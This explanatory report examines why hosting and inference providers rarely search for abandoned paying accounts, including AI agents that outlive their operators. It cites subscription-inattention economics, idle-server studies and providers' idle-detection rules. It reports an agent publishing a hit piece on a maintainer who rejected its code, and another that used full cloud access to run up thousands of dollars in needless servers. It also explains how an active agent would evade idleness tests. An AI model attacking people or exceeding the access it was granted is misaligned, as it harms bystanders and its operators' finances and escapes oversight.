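# Why hosting and inference providers have little reason to look for abandoned paying customers

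## What is an abandoned paying customer, and how does one come about?

An abandoned paying customer is an account that still pays for computing after its operator has died, dissolved or left for good. The operator is the person or organisation that started the software and is responsible for it. The payments go to hosting providers, which rent out servers, web space or virtual machines (simulated computers, many of which can share one physical server), or to inference providers, which run AI models and charge for their answers, usually by the amount of text processed. Some firms do both.

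Under metered pricing, customers pay by use, so a busier account brings the provider more revenue. A flat-rate customer pays a fixed fee regardless of use, so a busier account raises the provider's costs without adding revenue.

A forgotten AI agent can cause more problems than a forgotten website because the agent can send email, publish posts and spend money, while the website mostly sits idle.

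### How an agent keeps running

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and take actions towards a goal over many steps. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe a typical set-up from February 2026 in *Agents of Chaos*. They ran six agents day and night, each on its own virtual machine with 20 gigabytes of storage, rented through the hosting company Fly.io. The language model was a separate purchase. Two agents used Claude Opus, which Anthropic sells as a service, and the other four used Kimi K2.5.

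The software on the rented machine was OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents. It keeps the agent's instructions and notes in text files and sends them to the model with every call. By default, a timer called a heartbeat triggers a call every thirty minutes and gives the model a checklist. If nothing needs doing, the model returns a fixed phrase and the program waits for the next heartbeat. It can also run jobs at set times. No step in this loop needs a person, so the agent keeps running as long as somebody or something pays for the machine and the model calls.

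The agent may not do anything sensible in that time. The agents that Shapira and colleagues ran seldom used the timers to pursue anything alone and mostly asked their operators for instructions. One kept answering the same emails because nobody had given it a stopping condition. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) quotes a consultant who compared such an agent to "a toddler that needs to be overseen". Models have improved a lot since then, but providers charge for model calls whether the agent making them is capable or confused.

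### How payment outlasts the operator

The simplest way this happens is that the provider charges a card on file every month without asking anyone. Amazon's cloud-hosting business, AWS (2019), has a help page for people who get bills from accounts they do not remember opening. One common reason is that a free trial ran out while something was still running, after which AWS charges the normal rate. In Berry's thread *Tell me your surprise AWS bill story*, a customer called Mike Young described paying $50 a month for almost two years for a side project that Young had already shut off. The account was tied to an email address that no longer worked, so Young could not log in, and support was little help. Young ended the charges by cancelling the card, which a customer who had died could not have done.

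A user on an AWS forum asked *How can my business partners access my account upon my death*, and a reply supposed that AWS "must have come across it on plenty occasions". The reply linked to an earlier discussion of an account owner who had died, and suggested that surviving partners open a billing case, which relies on them to contact AWS first. This exchange is about as close as the public record comes to a case of a server that keeps running on a stored card after its operator dies. It concerns ordinary hosting, and nobody seems to have documented such a case with an AI agent.

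An agent that runs on prepaid credit can outlast its operator only until the credit runs out. The nearest case is *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese research project that gave each of six agents $600 and let them run until the money was gone. *Day 4*, a blog post by the first agent, sami (sami openlife), gives the terms as thirty days and $600 of credit for model calls, after which the agent had to earn its own money or stop. That much credit would keep an agent costing $300 a month running for two months after its operator died. But if the operator had switched on automatic top-up, the agent could run for as long as the stored card could be charged. The researchers were present throughout *OpenLife*, though, and there seems to be no report of a prepaid agent whose operator was gone.

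Companies can lose track of agents even when nobody has died. In a survey of 418 IT and security staff by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, 82% had come across a previously unknown agent in the past year, and only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. The security firm Arrakis examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over twelve weeks and found that 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days and 44% had not run for 180 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*). Arrakis sells a remedy for this problem, as does Token Security, which paid for the survey and helped write its questions. Some of the agents Arrakis counted also run only once a quarter by design. Still, agents could plausibly be forgotten when staff leave. Dodds (2026), in *When an engineer quits, their AI workflows break or keep running*, a post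 on a product's blog, describes agents that keep using a departed engineer's keys, the codes by which a program identifies itself to a provider. Mousicos (2026), in *The Risks When An AI Leader Leaves a Company*, adds that most small businesses can expect to have only one or two people who know how the agents work.

In each of these cases, the operator is a company that still exists, so strictly speaking the customer is not abandoned. Its account is unattended, meaning that nobody is watching it at present, whether or not anyone will come back to it. The account becomes abandoned if the company dissolves while its card or credit still works. Again, there is no documented case of an agent outliving its company in this way.

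That leaves income the agent earns for itself. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write down the break-even condition:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The left side is the revenue the agent can expect over some period, and the right side is its costs over the same period: model calls, outside tools, server and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts. An agent whose expected revenue covers these costs could continue even if its operator "loses interest or disappears".

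OpenLife is the best-described attempt, but none of its six agents earned enough to keep going before its $600 ran out. From 9 May 2026 the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day. On day 85 a stranger bought sami's book of essays for $5, which the researchers count as the first income an agent earned outside any task they had set. Ten days earlier, a post on the agent's blog, samiopenlife's *The Paper Got Rejected. Here Is What It Cost*, put total spending at about $2,370 and revenue at $50, from an early project. That spending figure is hard to reconcile with the funding described in the paper, which would have come to roughly $1,020 by then (the initial $600 plus about $420 of allowance). On either figure, income covered less than a twentieth of the cost.

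The researchers were monitoring, repairing and funding all six agents up to mid-June, where the paper's account stops. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* says instead that the researchers walked away, five agents died and sami supported itself, but its only source is a thread on X. Agents may have become better earners since mid-June, but the thread doesn't establish that.

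Spore.fun, a system launched in 2024, provides somewhat better evidence. Its agents hold their own cryptocurrency wallets and issue tokens to pay for their upkeep. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) cites a study that recorded both survival and extinction among them, so agents can support themselves financially, at least for a while. The paper does not report an agent whose human backers had died, and is a piece of speculative design about what might follow if they did. Even if an agent has a wallet, whoever administers the server can still shut it down, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out.

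The usual end of an abandoned account, however it is paid for, is probably a failed payment, since nobody is left to cancel. Hu and Fangting observe that no rule on a blockchain distinguishes a wallet whose owner is dead from one whose owner is asleep. An ordinary hosting provider that looks only at payments can't tell the difference either, but it can shut the server down, and a missed payment gives it a reason to. In the forum thread *AWS account suspension*, a customer complained of losing a server with $1,000 of development work on it over an unpaid $15, and was told that AWS sends notices about overdue bills and account closure. One thread is weak evidence of what usually happens, but a dead operator will not read the notices, and sooner or later the credit runs out, the bank hears of the death, or the card expires. Card-updating services, which pass a new card's details to the merchant,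 can delay the failure caused by an expired card.

### Idle accounts and busy ones

Providers have rules for some idle accounts, meaning those that pay for resources they barely use. With agents, though, idleness is a poor sign of abandonment, because a healthy agent spends much of its life waiting for a message, an approval or a scheduled hour. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, documentation from a company that sells a way round the problem, describes an agent that is dormant 99% of the time and still costs a whole server on traditional hosting. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) contrasts agents with batch jobs, which run towards an end. An agent need not have an end, and it can count as running while it only holds its state and waits.

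An abandoned agent may stay active even when it has nothing to do. In the first days that the agent sami ran, a timer woke it every five minutes, it found no tasks, and it went back to sleep. *Week 1* (sami openlife, 2026) reports that this used 85% of the budget. The researchers put each wake-up at a few cents. At five cents, even OpenClaw's less frequent heartbeat, which wakes an agent every half hour, would bring an inference provider about $70 a month while the agent did no work.

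Under metered pricing, a busy abandoned agent is good business for the provider because it uses a lot, its bills are paid on time, and nobody contacts support or negotiates the price. Even the person who started an agent can mistake its activity for real demand. A S's post *AI Agents Are Notorious* describes a developer who returned from a coffee break to $100 in new model charges and was briefly delighted, thinking they came from a rush of real users. They came from an agent the developer had started earlier and left running. A provider with thousands of accounts has less information about each one than that developer had.

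Outsiders also can't easily tell an unattended agent from an abandoned one. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to a widely used software library. After Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code, the agent published a long personal attack on him. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), reprinted by the AI Incident Database, Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and posted the attack without direction. The operator eventually came forward anonymously and described supervising the agent with replies of five to ten words. The agent ran on a virtual machine and switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it was doing. It kept running for six days after the attack, until Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down and its activity on the code-sharing site GitHub stopped.

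An agent with no operator could do the same sort of harm to a stranger, with nobody to correct it, answer for it or receive the stranger's request to stop. The firms selling it hosting and inference might then be the only ones able to switch it off.

### A dead operator and $300 a month

Suppose an operator pays one provider $300 a month for an agent's server and model calls. The provider's margin is $100 after the cost of serving the account. The operator dies, but the card on file still works, and the agent still runs every half hour and follows the instructions in its files.

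The figures are invented but plausible, since OpenLife's allowance of $15 a day comes to about $450 a month. Putting both services in one firm is a simplification that gives the provider a fuller view than either seller would have alone. If the card has two years left and nobody tells the bank, the provider will collect $7,200 from the dead operator's estate, $2,400 of it margin. A know-your-customer check, which requires a provider to establish who a customer is, would have put the operator's name on file at sign-up, but it would not reveal the death unless someone repeated it later.

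The provider could go looking for accounts like this on its own initiative, which is what searching means here, as opposed to answering a report. The case that it has little reason to do so rests on three claims:

- Abandoned customers bring in revenue, so a successful search costs the provider $100 a month in this example, on top of the cost of the search.
- Cutting off a paying customer is risky, because the operator may turn out to be alive, on holiday and entitled to the service. That would be a wrongful suspension.
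- Providers mostly practise complaint-driven enforcement, acting against an account only after an outsider reports it, so an agent that bothers nobody can run until the card fails.

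## How much do providers earn from customers nobody is attending to?

An abandoned customer whose card still works brings in revenue, but nobody seems to have measured how much hosting and inference providers earn from such customers in total. The best measurement of anything similar comes from household subscriptions, where most of the people paying are alive but no longer keep track of what they subscribe to.

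### Ten subscriptions and a new card

*Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) uses records from a large American payment card network to study ten popular subscription services between 2017 and 2021. The paper labels the services A to J because the agreement with the network did not allow naming them. They include entertainment, security, retail goods and newspapers.

A subscription normally renews unless the customer cancels it. But when a card expires or is lost, the customer usually has to enter the new card's details, or the subscription lapses. If customers always paid attention, about as many subscriptions would end in the month a card is replaced as in any other month, because anyone who no longer wanted the service would already have cancelled.

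The final sample had 635,021 subscriptions, each with a new card arriving 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up. The services lost an average of 8% of their original subscribers in each of the two months around the card's arrival, compared with 2% in an ordinary month. Einav and colleagues also found that spending on groceries and petrol recovered completely, so it is unlikely that customers had simply moved their spending to another card while they waited.

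The customers who dropped out may have forgotten the subscription, or they may have remembered it and found cancelling a nuisance. The data can't separate these, so the economists fitted a model of each. In both, v is what the service is worth to a subscriber in a given month, minus its price, and it drifts over time:

v_t = ρ·v_{t−1} + ε_t

Here ρ measures how strongly this month's value depends on last month's, and ε is a random monthly change. Every customer starts with a positive v, since otherwise they wouldn't have signed up.

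In the inattention model, a subscriber thinks about the subscription in any given month with probability λ, and cancels if v has fallen below zero. In the other months, the subscription renews automatically. When a new card arrives, λ is 1 because the customer has to decide whether to renew. In the switching-cost model, subscribers always pay attention, but cancelling takes effort κ, so they cancel only once v falls below −κ. When a new card arrives, renewing takes that effort instead, so they stay only if v is above κ.

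The average estimate of λ was 0.18 a month, which means a subscriber makes a real decision about once every five or six months. The estimates ranged from 0.045 for service I to 0.502 for service G. Einav and colleagues then simulated ten years of payments with and without inattention. Inattention raised revenue by 87% on average, ranging from 14% for service G to 230% for service B. Service B's customers stayed for an average of 14.2 months with inattention, compared with 3.9 months if they were fully attentive. About 70% of that service's revenue therefore came from inattention. The switching-cost model gave an average gain of 120%, ranging from 17% to 259%.

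The economists think inattention is probably the bigger cause, though they call the evidence circumstantial. It includes a survey in which nearly 90% of consumers underestimated what they spent on subscriptions.

They also simulated a rule under which a subscription ends every six months unless the customer renews it. The rule removed 45% of the extra revenue in the inattention model and 48% in the switching-cost model. Both simulations assume that the same people sign up at the same prices whatever the rule. This assumption probably overstates the effect on revenue, since a newspaper experiment by Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain found that fewer people sign up when a subscription renews automatically.

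The 87% estimate of the average gain from inattention could also be too low. Some merchants receive new card details automatically, so some customers never had to decide whether to keep paying. When Einav and colleagues assumed that customers paid attention to a new card only 75% of the time, the average gain rose to 108%.

### From households to hosting

These large effects can't be applied directly to hosting. The study left out business and prepaid cards, and businesses buy much of the world's computing. A company may have a bookkeeper who questions every charge, or so many charges that nobody notices $300 a month. Attention also varies a lot between customers. Among people who had used a card to borrow cash, a rough sign of low financial sophistication, inattention raised revenue by 227%, compared with 87% for everyone else.

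Large companies can fail to notice what they spend on AI. *Amazon’s $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI’s runaway costs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon spent $1.8 million, 860% over budget, on a failed job using Anthropic's model Claude. Nobody noticed for nearly five months, according to *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026). Amazon sells tools for controlling this kind of spending. It had left the spending unattended, though, rather than abandoned it.

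Einav and colleagues' sample also excluded most dead customers, so the 87% figure describes almost only living ones. They dropped any account where more than a month passed between the last use of the old card and the first use of the new one, and they kept only accounts with at least one transaction in each of 25 months. A dead subscriber's new card would normally go unused, so that account would be dropped.

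A dead operator still fits the inattention model, as a customer whose λ is permanently zero. In the earlier example of the $300-a-month agent, a living operator who had lost interest in it, with the average λ of 0.18, would notice after five or six months, having paid about $1,700. A dead operator pays $7,200 before the card fails. An abandoned customer is therefore worth more to the provider than a forgetful one, but abandoned customers are surely far rarer.

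The study also measured revenue rather than profit, which may behave differently. An unused streaming subscription costs the seller very little to provide, but an agent that calls a model every half hour uses computing each time. In the example, serving the agent costs the provider $200 for every $300 in revenue.

### Cloud waste and servers that do nothing

People who write about forgotten computing often cite figures for cloud waste, meaning money spent on rented computing that does nothing useful. Flexera (2026), which sells software for managing technology costs, put waste at 29% of cloud spending in its latest *State of the Cloud* report, up from 27% in the *2025 State of the Cloud Report* (2025). Flexera attributes the rise, the first in five years, to AI workloads, whose use is hard to forecast.

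The 29% is an estimate by survey respondents, not a measurement of server use. Flexera surveyed 753 people who make decisions about cloud computing or use it, 62% of them in the United States. As TechInformed explains, the figure is the share of spending on rented infrastructure and development platforms that respondents thought was avoidable or of no useful value. They could count a server that was twice as big as its job required, even if somebody used it every day. A two-point change between surveys of about 750 people's estimates is also weak evidence of a trend.

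The survey is an especially poor guide to abandonment because an abandoned customer can't answer it. Most of Flexera's respondents (63%) work for organisations that have a team for managing cloud costs. They may waste money, but they are still attending to their accounts, and many are trying to waste less.

Older studies did measure machines directly. Koomey and Taylor (2015) examined about 4,000 servers in five corporate data centres and found that about 30% had done nothing useful for six months in 2014. They used this finding and earlier industry figures to estimate that there were 3.6 million such "comatose" servers in the United States and 10 million worldwide.

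*Zombie/Comatose Servers Redux* (Koomey and Taylor, 2017), a follow-up with roughly four times as many servers, found that about a quarter of servers were comatose in companies that had taken no action. Among virtual machines, the share was about 30%. The data came from TSO Logic, a firm whose software finds unused servers. The firm took readings every five minutes and grouped them into fifteen-minute intervals. A server counted as comatose if it showed no network, user, connection, memory or processor activity for at least six months, and as active if it showed some activity in at least 5% of the intervals.

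This is better evidence than a survey, but it comes from machines that companies ran in their own data centres a decade ago. Those idle servers wasted their owners' money but earned no rent for a hosting provider. The definition also misses most of what an abandoned agent would do. An agent that wakes every half hour would show activity in about half of the fifteen-minute intervals, ten times the threshold for an active server, so Koomey and Taylor would have counted its server as active.

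After the owners saw the measurements, the share of comatose machines in the four data centres covered by both studies fell from 34% to 8% within a year. Telling people about unused machines can evidently be very effective. But these owners kept the savings, while a hosting provider that told its customers about unused machines would lose the rent.

### Why competition doesn't fix it

If one hosting provider earns part of its revenue from forgetful customers, a rival might be expected to compete for their business by promising to warn them.

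*Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson, 2006) explains why this may not happen. The paper is about products with a low headline price and expensive extras that some buyers overlook, such as printers and their ink. Its argument also applies to forgotten renewals.

Suppose it costs a provider $100 to serve a customer for a year. Half of its customers then forget to cancel, and each brings in another $40 of profit before noticing. That averages $20 per customer, so competition pushes the first year's fee down to $80. A rival that warns everybody earns nothing from forgetful customers and must charge $100. The rival can advertise how the first provider makes its money, but this would help the first provider, because a customer who understands the scheme does best to buy there for $80 and set a reminder to cancel,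 as long as the reminder is less trouble than paying $20 more.

Einav and colleagues also cite theoretical work from 2004, in which DellaVigna and Malmendier showed that firms can use automatic renewal to profit from customers who overestimate their future self-control.

The argument only partly applies to abandoned customers. Nobody can set a reminder to cancel after their own death, although prepaid credit without automatic top-up has much the same effect. The income from abandoned accounts is also probably too small to lower anyone's prices. But the conclusion doesn't depend on lower prices, because a customer who has gone for good can't reward the provider that noticed. A living customer might appreciate a warning and spend the savings on something else from the same firm, whereas a dead operator's estate will most likely just close the account.

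A provider can also sell warnings about unused resources. AWS's Trusted Advisor tool points out unused network gateways, which connect private servers to the internet and are easily forgotten after a move. The newsletter Last Week in AWS complains that customers see these warnings only if they pay for AWS support. Selling the warnings gives AWS some incentive to build the tool, but only customers who are attending to their accounts would buy them.

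### Refunds, disputes and unpaid bills

A provider doesn't always keep what it charges. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) gives the original account of how, in May 2026, an AI agent tried to join DN42, a network that hobbyists run to practise the technology behind the internet. The agent asked the network's volunteers to register it so it could index the network, and said its AWS key would expire the following week. The operator shut it down after 24 hours, and AWS billed them $6,531.30.

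InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes how the agent spent so much. The operator had given it full access to the AWS account. It chose five large servers with 48 processors each, plus other equipment, for the scan, then ran its set-up instructions repeatedly, which duplicated everything. Community members estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the work. The operator noticed only when the charge reached the card, and AWS later agreed to reduce the bill to $1,894.

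AWS therefore gave up 71% of the charge. It has made similar concessions before. Willison (2024), in *How an empty S3 bucket can make your AWS bill explode*, describes a customer, Maciej Pocwierz, whose storage folder happened to share its name with a placeholder in widely used software. The folder received 100 million requests in one day, at $5 per million, and AWS refunded the bill "as an exception".

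In both cases a living customer complained. Refunds like these reduce what providers earn from people who stop paying attention and later come back, but a dead operator won't ask for one. An executor might ask for a refund or dispute the payments through the bank, which can take the money back from the provider. With the $100 margin in the example, the provider would lose $2,400, its entire profit on the account, if the estate recovered eight of the 24 monthly payments.

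Unpaid bills are a more direct cost. Under metered pricing, a provider often supplies the computing first and charges later. If the customer's card fails and the agent runs for another month before the provider shuts it down, the provider has spent $200 on service that nobody will pay for, equal to two months' margin.

A sudden surge could cost far more. InfoQ also reports that AWS charged a three-person agency $14,000 for a single day, when it normally paid $10 to $15 a month, after attackers stole its keys and used them to run Claude. On an abandoned account, nobody would notice the theft, and a card that covered $15 might well be declined for $14,000. Providers therefore have good reason to watch for unusual spending, but an abandoned agent on a steady $300 a month doesn't show any.

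There seem to be no public figures on how often abandoned accounts end in refunds, disputes or unpaid bills. A provider could calculate its own losses from failed payments, but it would still have to find out which of those customers had left permanently.

### The sum at stake

A rough estimate of monthly revenue from abandoned customers needs four numbers:

revenue = N × q × L × p

N is the number of paying accounts, q is the share of operators who disappear each year without cancelling, L is the average number of years their payments continue afterwards, and p is the monthly payment.

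Suppose a provider has 100,000 accounts, each paying $300 a month. Each year, one operator in 1,000 disappears without cancelling, and their payments continue for another year. About 100 accounts are therefore abandoned at any time. They bring in $30,000 a month, of which $10,000 is margin. That is 0.1% of the provider's total revenue of $30 million a month. If ten times as many operators disappeared, the share would be 1%.

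The provider knows N, and OpenLife's allowance gives some evidence for p, though many accounts pay far less. *An AWS bug turned a 5-cent bill into $2.5 billion* (Toohey, 2026) describes an AWS customer who paid about five cents a month for storage untouched since 2023, and who took notice when a billing error produced an alert for $2.5 billion. The life of a card usually limits L. There is no good evidence for q, the most important number. Multiplying a provider's revenue by Flexera's 29%, or by any figure from the subscription study, would not make up for this, because those figures describe customers who are still there.

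An abandoned account with a working card is usually profitable, and finding it would end the profit, but it is hard to argue that providers depend on this money. Small sums can still influence individual decisions. In internal messages at the American internet provider Cox, staff mentioned a subscriber's monthly fees when deciding whether to keep an account open. But if the true share is anywhere near 0.1%, a provider would hardly notice losing it, and the better explanation for not searching may be that nobody at the firm would gain from it.

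## When do providers already look for idle accounts?

If providers don't look for abandoned customers because nobody at the firm would gain from finding them, they should look harder when an unused account costs them money. Some firms rent out computing and also give some of it away, so we can compare how the same firm treats paying and free customers.

### When the provider bears the cost

Oracle offers small virtual machines free with no time limit, but it may reclaim idle ones. According to Oracle's *Always Free Resources*, a machine counts as idle if, over seven days, its processor use is below 20% for at least 95% of the time and its network use is below 20%. For one type of machine to count as idle, its memory use must also be below 20%.

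Oracle appears to exempt paying customers when it reclaims idle machines. In the forum thread *Trying to upgrade to Pay As You Go from free tier*, a customer quotes an email in which Oracle said it would reclaim these machines "from Always Free customers only". The customer responded by trying to switch to a paid account.

In another thread, *OCI wants to reclaim my idle Always Free instances*, a customer complained that Oracle had shut down two machines that ran 24 hours a day. Oracle may have applied its rule correctly, because a machine can be on all day and still do very little. An agent's server often does little because the heavy computing happens at the inference provider. If a half-hourly heartbeat keeps the processor busy for one minute, the processor is quiet about 97% of the time. Such an agent could fail Oracle's processor test even if its operator reads its reports every morning.

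Oracle also has a rule for whole accounts. According to its *OCI Cloud Free Tier FAQ*, free accounts left idle for 30 days "may be deemed abandoned", and Oracle can then suspend or close them. This rule tests for idleness rather than abandonment, since someone on a long holiday would also meet it.

Oracle asks free customers for a payment card to confirm who they are, and may periodically check that the card is still valid. This would catch a cancelled card but not a dead customer's card that still worked. Providers also have a reason to look for stolen cards. If someone pays for cryptocurrency mining with one, the real cardholder can reclaim the payments, and the provider has to pay for the computing. But miners use as much processor time as they can get, so a provider would look for them among its busiest accounts.

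A paid account may help a customer even when the machine is free. InfoQ's *Oracle Quietly Halves Free Tier Ampere A1 Compute Limits* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Oracle cut its free allowance from four processor cores and 24 gigabytes of memory to two cores and 12 gigabytes. Oracle shut down larger machines on free accounts until their owners resized them. Support staff reportedly told pay-as-you-go customers they could keep the old allowance at no charge, although Oracle's documentation gives the lower limit for everyone.

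Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and small apps built on them, also treats free and paid hardware differently. By default, it puts an app on free hardware to sleep after 48 hours without use. Hugging Face's *Using GPU Spaces* says that apps on paid hardware run indefinitely unless the owner chooses a sleep time, and that the company charges by the minute whether or not anybody uses them. The cheapest graphics chip on its price list costs $0.40 an hour, or about $290 a month, close to the cost of the $300 agent in the earlier example. If the owner of an app on paid hardware died, it would by default keep running until the payments failed.

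Many of the people whose apps go to sleep pay for a plan. Hugging Face's *Spaces Overview* says that creating most apps that need a server now requires a paid plan, even if the app then runs on free hardware. So whether an app is put to sleep seems to depend on whether anyone pays for the machine it runs on, rather than on whether its owner is a paying customer.

According to an older version of Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation*, inactivity is measured by the time since the last request to the app. On free hardware, an agent that is working constantly could therefore be put to sleep by the end of the second day if nobody visits it. A lack of requests is a better sign of abandonment than a quiet processor, but this rule would also stop a useful agent that only sends messages out.

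Flat-rate pricing gives a provider a reason to look for busy accounts rather than idle ones. In July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly limits for Claude subscribers, which VentureBeat reported would start on 28 August and apply on top of the existing five-hour limits. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that some people were running its programming agent, Claude Code, "continuously in the background, 24/7". One subscriber on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the model. Anthropic expected the limits to affect less than 5% of subscribers.

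Anthropic evidently noticed agents that ran around the clock, and it acted because they were expensive. But a usage limit applies equally to an enthusiast and to an agent whose operator has died. If the abandoned agent stays under the limit, the provider has no more reason to examine it than it had before the limit existed.

### When the customer bears the cost

Amazon, Microsoft and Google also measure idleness for paying customers. The tests below come from AWS, Microsoft and Google Cloud's *Unattended project recommender*. A Google Cloud project is a container for a customer's servers, data and permissions.

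| What the provider examines | What it flags | What it advises |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon: servers | Processor use that peaks below 5%, and under 5 megabytes of network traffic a day, for 14 days | Shut down or consolidate |
| Microsoft: virtual machines | Over seven days, processor use below 3% at least 95% of the time and outgoing network use below 2%; average processor use no higher than 2% in the last three days | Shut down |
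| Google: little-used projects | Low activity for 30 days, and no use of the project's access tokens for 180 days | Review or delete |
| Google: busy projects | High activity, but every owner has been inactive for 90 days or has left the company | Appoint a new owner |

In every case, the customer decides whether to act on the provider's advice. Microsoft lets customers dismiss or postpone a recommendation, and lists good reasons for a machine to be idle, such as standing by in case another one fails. AWS analyses only the accounts of customers who have opted in. It will automatically delete one kind of idle resource, storage volumes that have been detached from any server for at least 32 days. The customer has to set up a rule for this, and AWS saves a copy of each volume before deleting it.

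In June 2026, AWS added six more services to its idle reports, including rented desktops. Its announcement gives the example of a desktop for "a contractor who left". AWS waits 63 days, about two billing cycles plus a week, before flagging a desktop, because some people log in only for payroll or the monthly accounts. One screenshot shows an unused database costing $112.40 a month and an unused desktop costing $48.50. AWS can tell customers what an unused machine costs, but it keeps charging them until they act.

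Google's test for busy projects is the most relevant to abandoned agents because it checks for human attention separately from machine activity. It would suit a company whose engineer has left an agent running. If the service is switched on and they have the right permissions, the project's owners and the company's administrators and billing managers can see the recommendation to appoint a new owner. The engineer's colleagues can then do so. But someone who works alone may fill all of these roles, and after that person's death the recommendation would appear only in their own account.

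According to The Cyber Post, Google's Unattended Project Recommender grew out of a prototype for cleaning up the company's own unattended projects, which had worried its security team. Google was paying for those projects and could order its staff to deal with them. In August 2021, Google offered the tool to customers, who would receive its findings as suggestions (Melnyk and Inamov, 2021, *Introducing Unattended Project Recommender*).

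Google has also estimated that deleting every customer's idle projects would save 600,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide, according to Computing's *Google lets cloud users identify idle workloads to reduce emissions*. To produce that number, Google presumably had to work out roughly how much idle computing its customers had, which suggests that a large provider can find such projects.

### Two companies that gave up the money

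The clearest exception to this pattern is Microsoft's Azure cloud, which deletes a customised AI model's deployment if it receives no calls for 15 days. Customers make these models by training an existing model further on their own examples. While a model is deployed, Microsoft keeps it ready to answer questions and charges by the hour, even if none arrive.

This can cost Microsoft a fair amount of revenue. In the forum thread *Hosting Costs?*, a customer was paying $1.70 an hour for a deployed version of GPT-4o. At that rate, Microsoft would collect about $610 during the 15 idle days and then give up more than $1,200 a month.

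AWS sells a similar service and looks for almost the same sign of disuse, an endpoint (the address where programs send requests) that has received no calls for 14 days. When it finds one, AWS only suggests that the customer check whether the endpoint is still needed, and only if the customer has opted in. Both companies can detect disuse, so something other than detection must explain their different responses.

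Microsoft's documentation doesn't explain the rule, but one possible reason is that a deployed model occupies hardware that other customers would pay to use. The rule is also unusually safe. Microsoft keeps the customised model free of charge and the customer can deploy it again at any time, so a mistake only interrupts the service, whereas deleting a whole server could destroy the only copy of somebody's work. Fifteen days without a single call is also much stronger evidence that nobody needs a service than 15 days of low processor use.

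In May 2020, Netflix said it would ask members to confirm that they wanted to stay if they had watched nothing in their first year or had stopped watching for more than two years, and would cancel the subscriptions of those who didn't reply. Netflix gave up revenue by doing this. Freeing up hardware is a less likely reason here, since a member who watches nothing uses very little of it. Bloomberg's *Paying for Netflix But Not Watching?* calls it a "time-honored tradition" for subscription services to hope that inactive customers won't notice the charges.

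Subscription Insider (2020) reports that this affected less than half of 1% of members, or a few hundred thousand people, and that Netflix had already allowed for them in its financial forecasts. If 300,000 members each paid $10 a month, the company would have given up $3 million a month, nearly all of it profit. That is a real loss, but a small one for a company of that size, and the policy earned Netflix some flattering headlines. Mistaken cancellations were also easy to reverse, because anyone who rejoined within ten months would find their profiles and favourites intact.

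A hosting provider could probably afford a policy like Netflix's, since the rough estimate above put revenue from abandoned customers at between 0.1% and 1% of a provider's total. The main difference is that switching off a server by mistake could stop somebody's business, while a lapsed Netflix subscription would at worst leave the customer without Netflix for an evening.

### Does a shortage change the calculation?

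During 2026, computing became scarce enough that idle capacity might have become a problem for providers too. InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as saying that large blocks of capacity were mostly sold out through 2027 and that customers had already taken part of 2028. AWS still holds some machines back for customers who rent without a long commitment, but some of these customers report trouble getting even ordinary servers.

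When a provider has plenty of spare machines, shutting down the $300 agent costs it $100 a month in margin. When it is sold out, another customer will take the freed capacity, probably at the same price. The provider then neither loses nor gains margin by shutting down the abandoned account, but it still has to pay for the search and risk a wrongful suspension. A shortage therefore gives it a reason to search only if the next customer would pay more, or if turning customers away would lose it future business.

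In a shortage, however, a busy flat-rate subscriber becomes even more expensive for a provider that could have sold the same computing to somebody else. That gives the provider a stronger reason to tighten its usage limits. As with Anthropic's limits, doing so would not require it to find out which customers are still there.

Events so far mostly fit this reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon cracks down on 'CPU waste' among engineers* describes Amazon cracking down on its own staff's little-used servers, which Amazon itself pays for. *Poor resource utilization leaves AI capacity idle amid shortages* (Stevens, 2026) quotes a ScaleOps executive who says that paid-for capacity still sits idle. ScaleOps sells software for managing cloud resources, so it has an interest in making this claim.

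The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reports brokers' accounts of AI start-ups quietly trying to rent out servers they had committed to but didn't need. A start-up can do this only if somebody there is still keeping track of its servers. There seem to be no reports of a provider responding to the shortage by taking back idle capacity from a customer who was still paying for it.

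### Looking for absent people instead of idle machines

Providers can generally detect idle accounts but have little reason to act on them. Abandoned agents are harder to detect because many of them aren't idle. An agent that wakes every half hour makes 48 model calls a day, so it would never meet Microsoft's rule, which requires 15 days without a call. It could also avoid being flagged by Amazon's test for idle servers if it sent 110 kilobytes of instructions and notes with each call, because its traffic would then exceed the test's limit of 5 megabytes a day.

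Better idleness tests wouldn't detect an abandoned agent that is still working. A provider would have to look for activity by the operator, as Google does when it checks whether a project's owners are active. That test would also flag many living operators, because someone who gives an agent instructions by email or chat may have no reason to sign in to the hosting account for months.

Netflix's method is a sensible way to identify abandoned accounts. A hosting provider could ask customers who had not signed in for a year whether they still wanted the service, and suspend the accounts of those who didn't reply after several reminders. Both parts of this method already exist, but no provider seems to have combined them for customers who pay for servers or model calls.

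Many agents can read and answer their operator's email, so an agent might confirm that the service was still wanted even after its operator had died. To check on accounts run by agents, the provider would have to ask for something the agent couldn't supply, such as a phone call with the operator.

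## Do providers act on a problem before someone complains?

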